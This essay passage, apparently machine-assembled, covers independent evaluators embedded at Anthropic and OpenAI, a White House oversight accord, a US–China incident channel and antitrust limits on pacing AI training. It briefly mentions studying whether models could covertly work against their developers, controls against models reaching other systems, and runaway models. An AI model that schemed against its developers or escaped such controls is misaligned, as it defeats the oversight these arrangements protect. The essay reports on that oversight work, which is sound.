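In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can publish its assessments without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms handle the trade-off between transparency and security fairly well, because Anthropic can protect methods that rivals could copy but cannot suppress a bad finding.

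METR's assessment of Anthropic is limited in scale and purpose. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because reading its internal reports would take most of their time. METR's task is to assess models, incidents and safety practices. With suitable access, its staff might also be able to confirm that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, but nobody has asked them to account for all the company's chips.

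Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, illustrates the risk of capture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The connection gives a rival good reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture, though it does not prove that Accenture will be lenient.

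OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's access on 12 September. On 16 November, his company signed agreements for four pilots. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one METR proposed.
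- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, the four evaluators do not get employee-level access. They cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers can then draw their own conclusions, though OpenAI might refuse because the information is confidential, not only because it is embarrassing.

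Access to staff is particularly sensitive because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputed the researchers' account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and staff reports are among the few kinds of evidence that could reveal an undeclared training run.

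METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing to a shared auditor. But its mandates at the two companies differ, so its reports will not show which company is using more compute, and no agreement between the companies gives it a common rule to enforce. If it became a shared auditor, it would probably need separate teams, so that nobody who knew one company's methods worked inside the other.

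### The White House accord

The six signatories of the September accord promised four layers of oversight: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they will meet regularly to work on standards.

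At a later meeting with officials, the companies accepted dates, which Reuters reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

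As of early December, neither date has passed. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds this plausible. The accord's commitments are weaker than Altman's earlier pledge, so a company could meet them without giving any outsider the same access as an employee.

A separate federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes a voluntary scheme from June under which the government can examine frontier models before release. Officials could use that scheme to learn how capable a finished model is, but they would learn little about a training run still in progress.

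The next table compares what these arrangements open up, including the US–China dialogue.

| Arrangement | Private information it opens | Who receives it | What rivals could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal models, incidents and safety practices | Six METR researchers, then the public through their reports | Published weaknesses and signs of capability, but probably not methods |
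| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, training records and tests | Four organisations, each with a limited task | Less, because of the narrower scope and limits on publication |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | Its own auditor and board | Very little unless the company publishes more |
| US–China dialogue | Serious incidents and testing practices, if the governments share them | The other government | That a model failed, and perhaps how |

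Rivals learn little they could exploit from any of these, which helps explain why companies accepted them, but rivals also learn almost nothing about whether a competitor has kept to a limit on compute.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion of an incident alert system. Days later, during Xi's state visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

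On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have published an account of that meeting by early December.

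Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar notes that they still have to decide which operations the understanding covers.

A channel for reporting incidents is useful even without verification, because both countries may want to know that a strange attack came from a runaway model and not from the other's army. But each government chooses what to report. A detailed alert could expose a company's security weaknesses, which is why Thurnherr would not share such reports across a wide network. A vague alert might not reassure anybody. The channel therefore cannot yet serve as a check on training, although officials who use it regularly might find it easier to ask each other about an alarm later.

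### When restraint is illegal

Companies that agree to limit their output, monitor one another and punish cheating act much like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel model. The similarity makes the model's mathematics useful, but it also creates a legal problem for A, B and C.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts use two tests. Some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal *per se*, meaning the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

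A pacing agreement could fall under the first test. Holland & Knight thinks safety arguments would be unlikely to save it if a court saw it as a naked restriction on output. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when an engineering society claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Companies would be in a stronger legal position if they funded safety research together and each decided its own timetable, but that would remove the mutual promise that makes a cap worth having.

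Exchanging data creates a separate risk. If A knew B's chip capacity and training schedule, the two could slow down together or keep prices high without signing anything. A shared auditor that reports only compliance reduces both this risk and the leakage of secrets, but it does not change the legal character of the cap itself.

The existing antitrust safe harbour is narrow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing. It recommends involving the government early and names new legislation as a possible remedy. Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Altman has said that companies need not wait for an exemption to work on safety. This is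 true of embedded evaluators, but it is much less clear that companies could agree to a joint cap without an exemption.

Gomez opposes a waiver because it would let a small group of companies write the rules for everyone else. His concern is reasonable, since a cap that protects the public from a dangerous model can also protect the leading companies from a challenger. Congress could limit the waiver to a stated cap and the auditor's findings, give it an end date, and let companies outside the agreement object before it took effect. Alternatively, Congress could impose the cap by law, which would also bind D if D trained its models in the United States.
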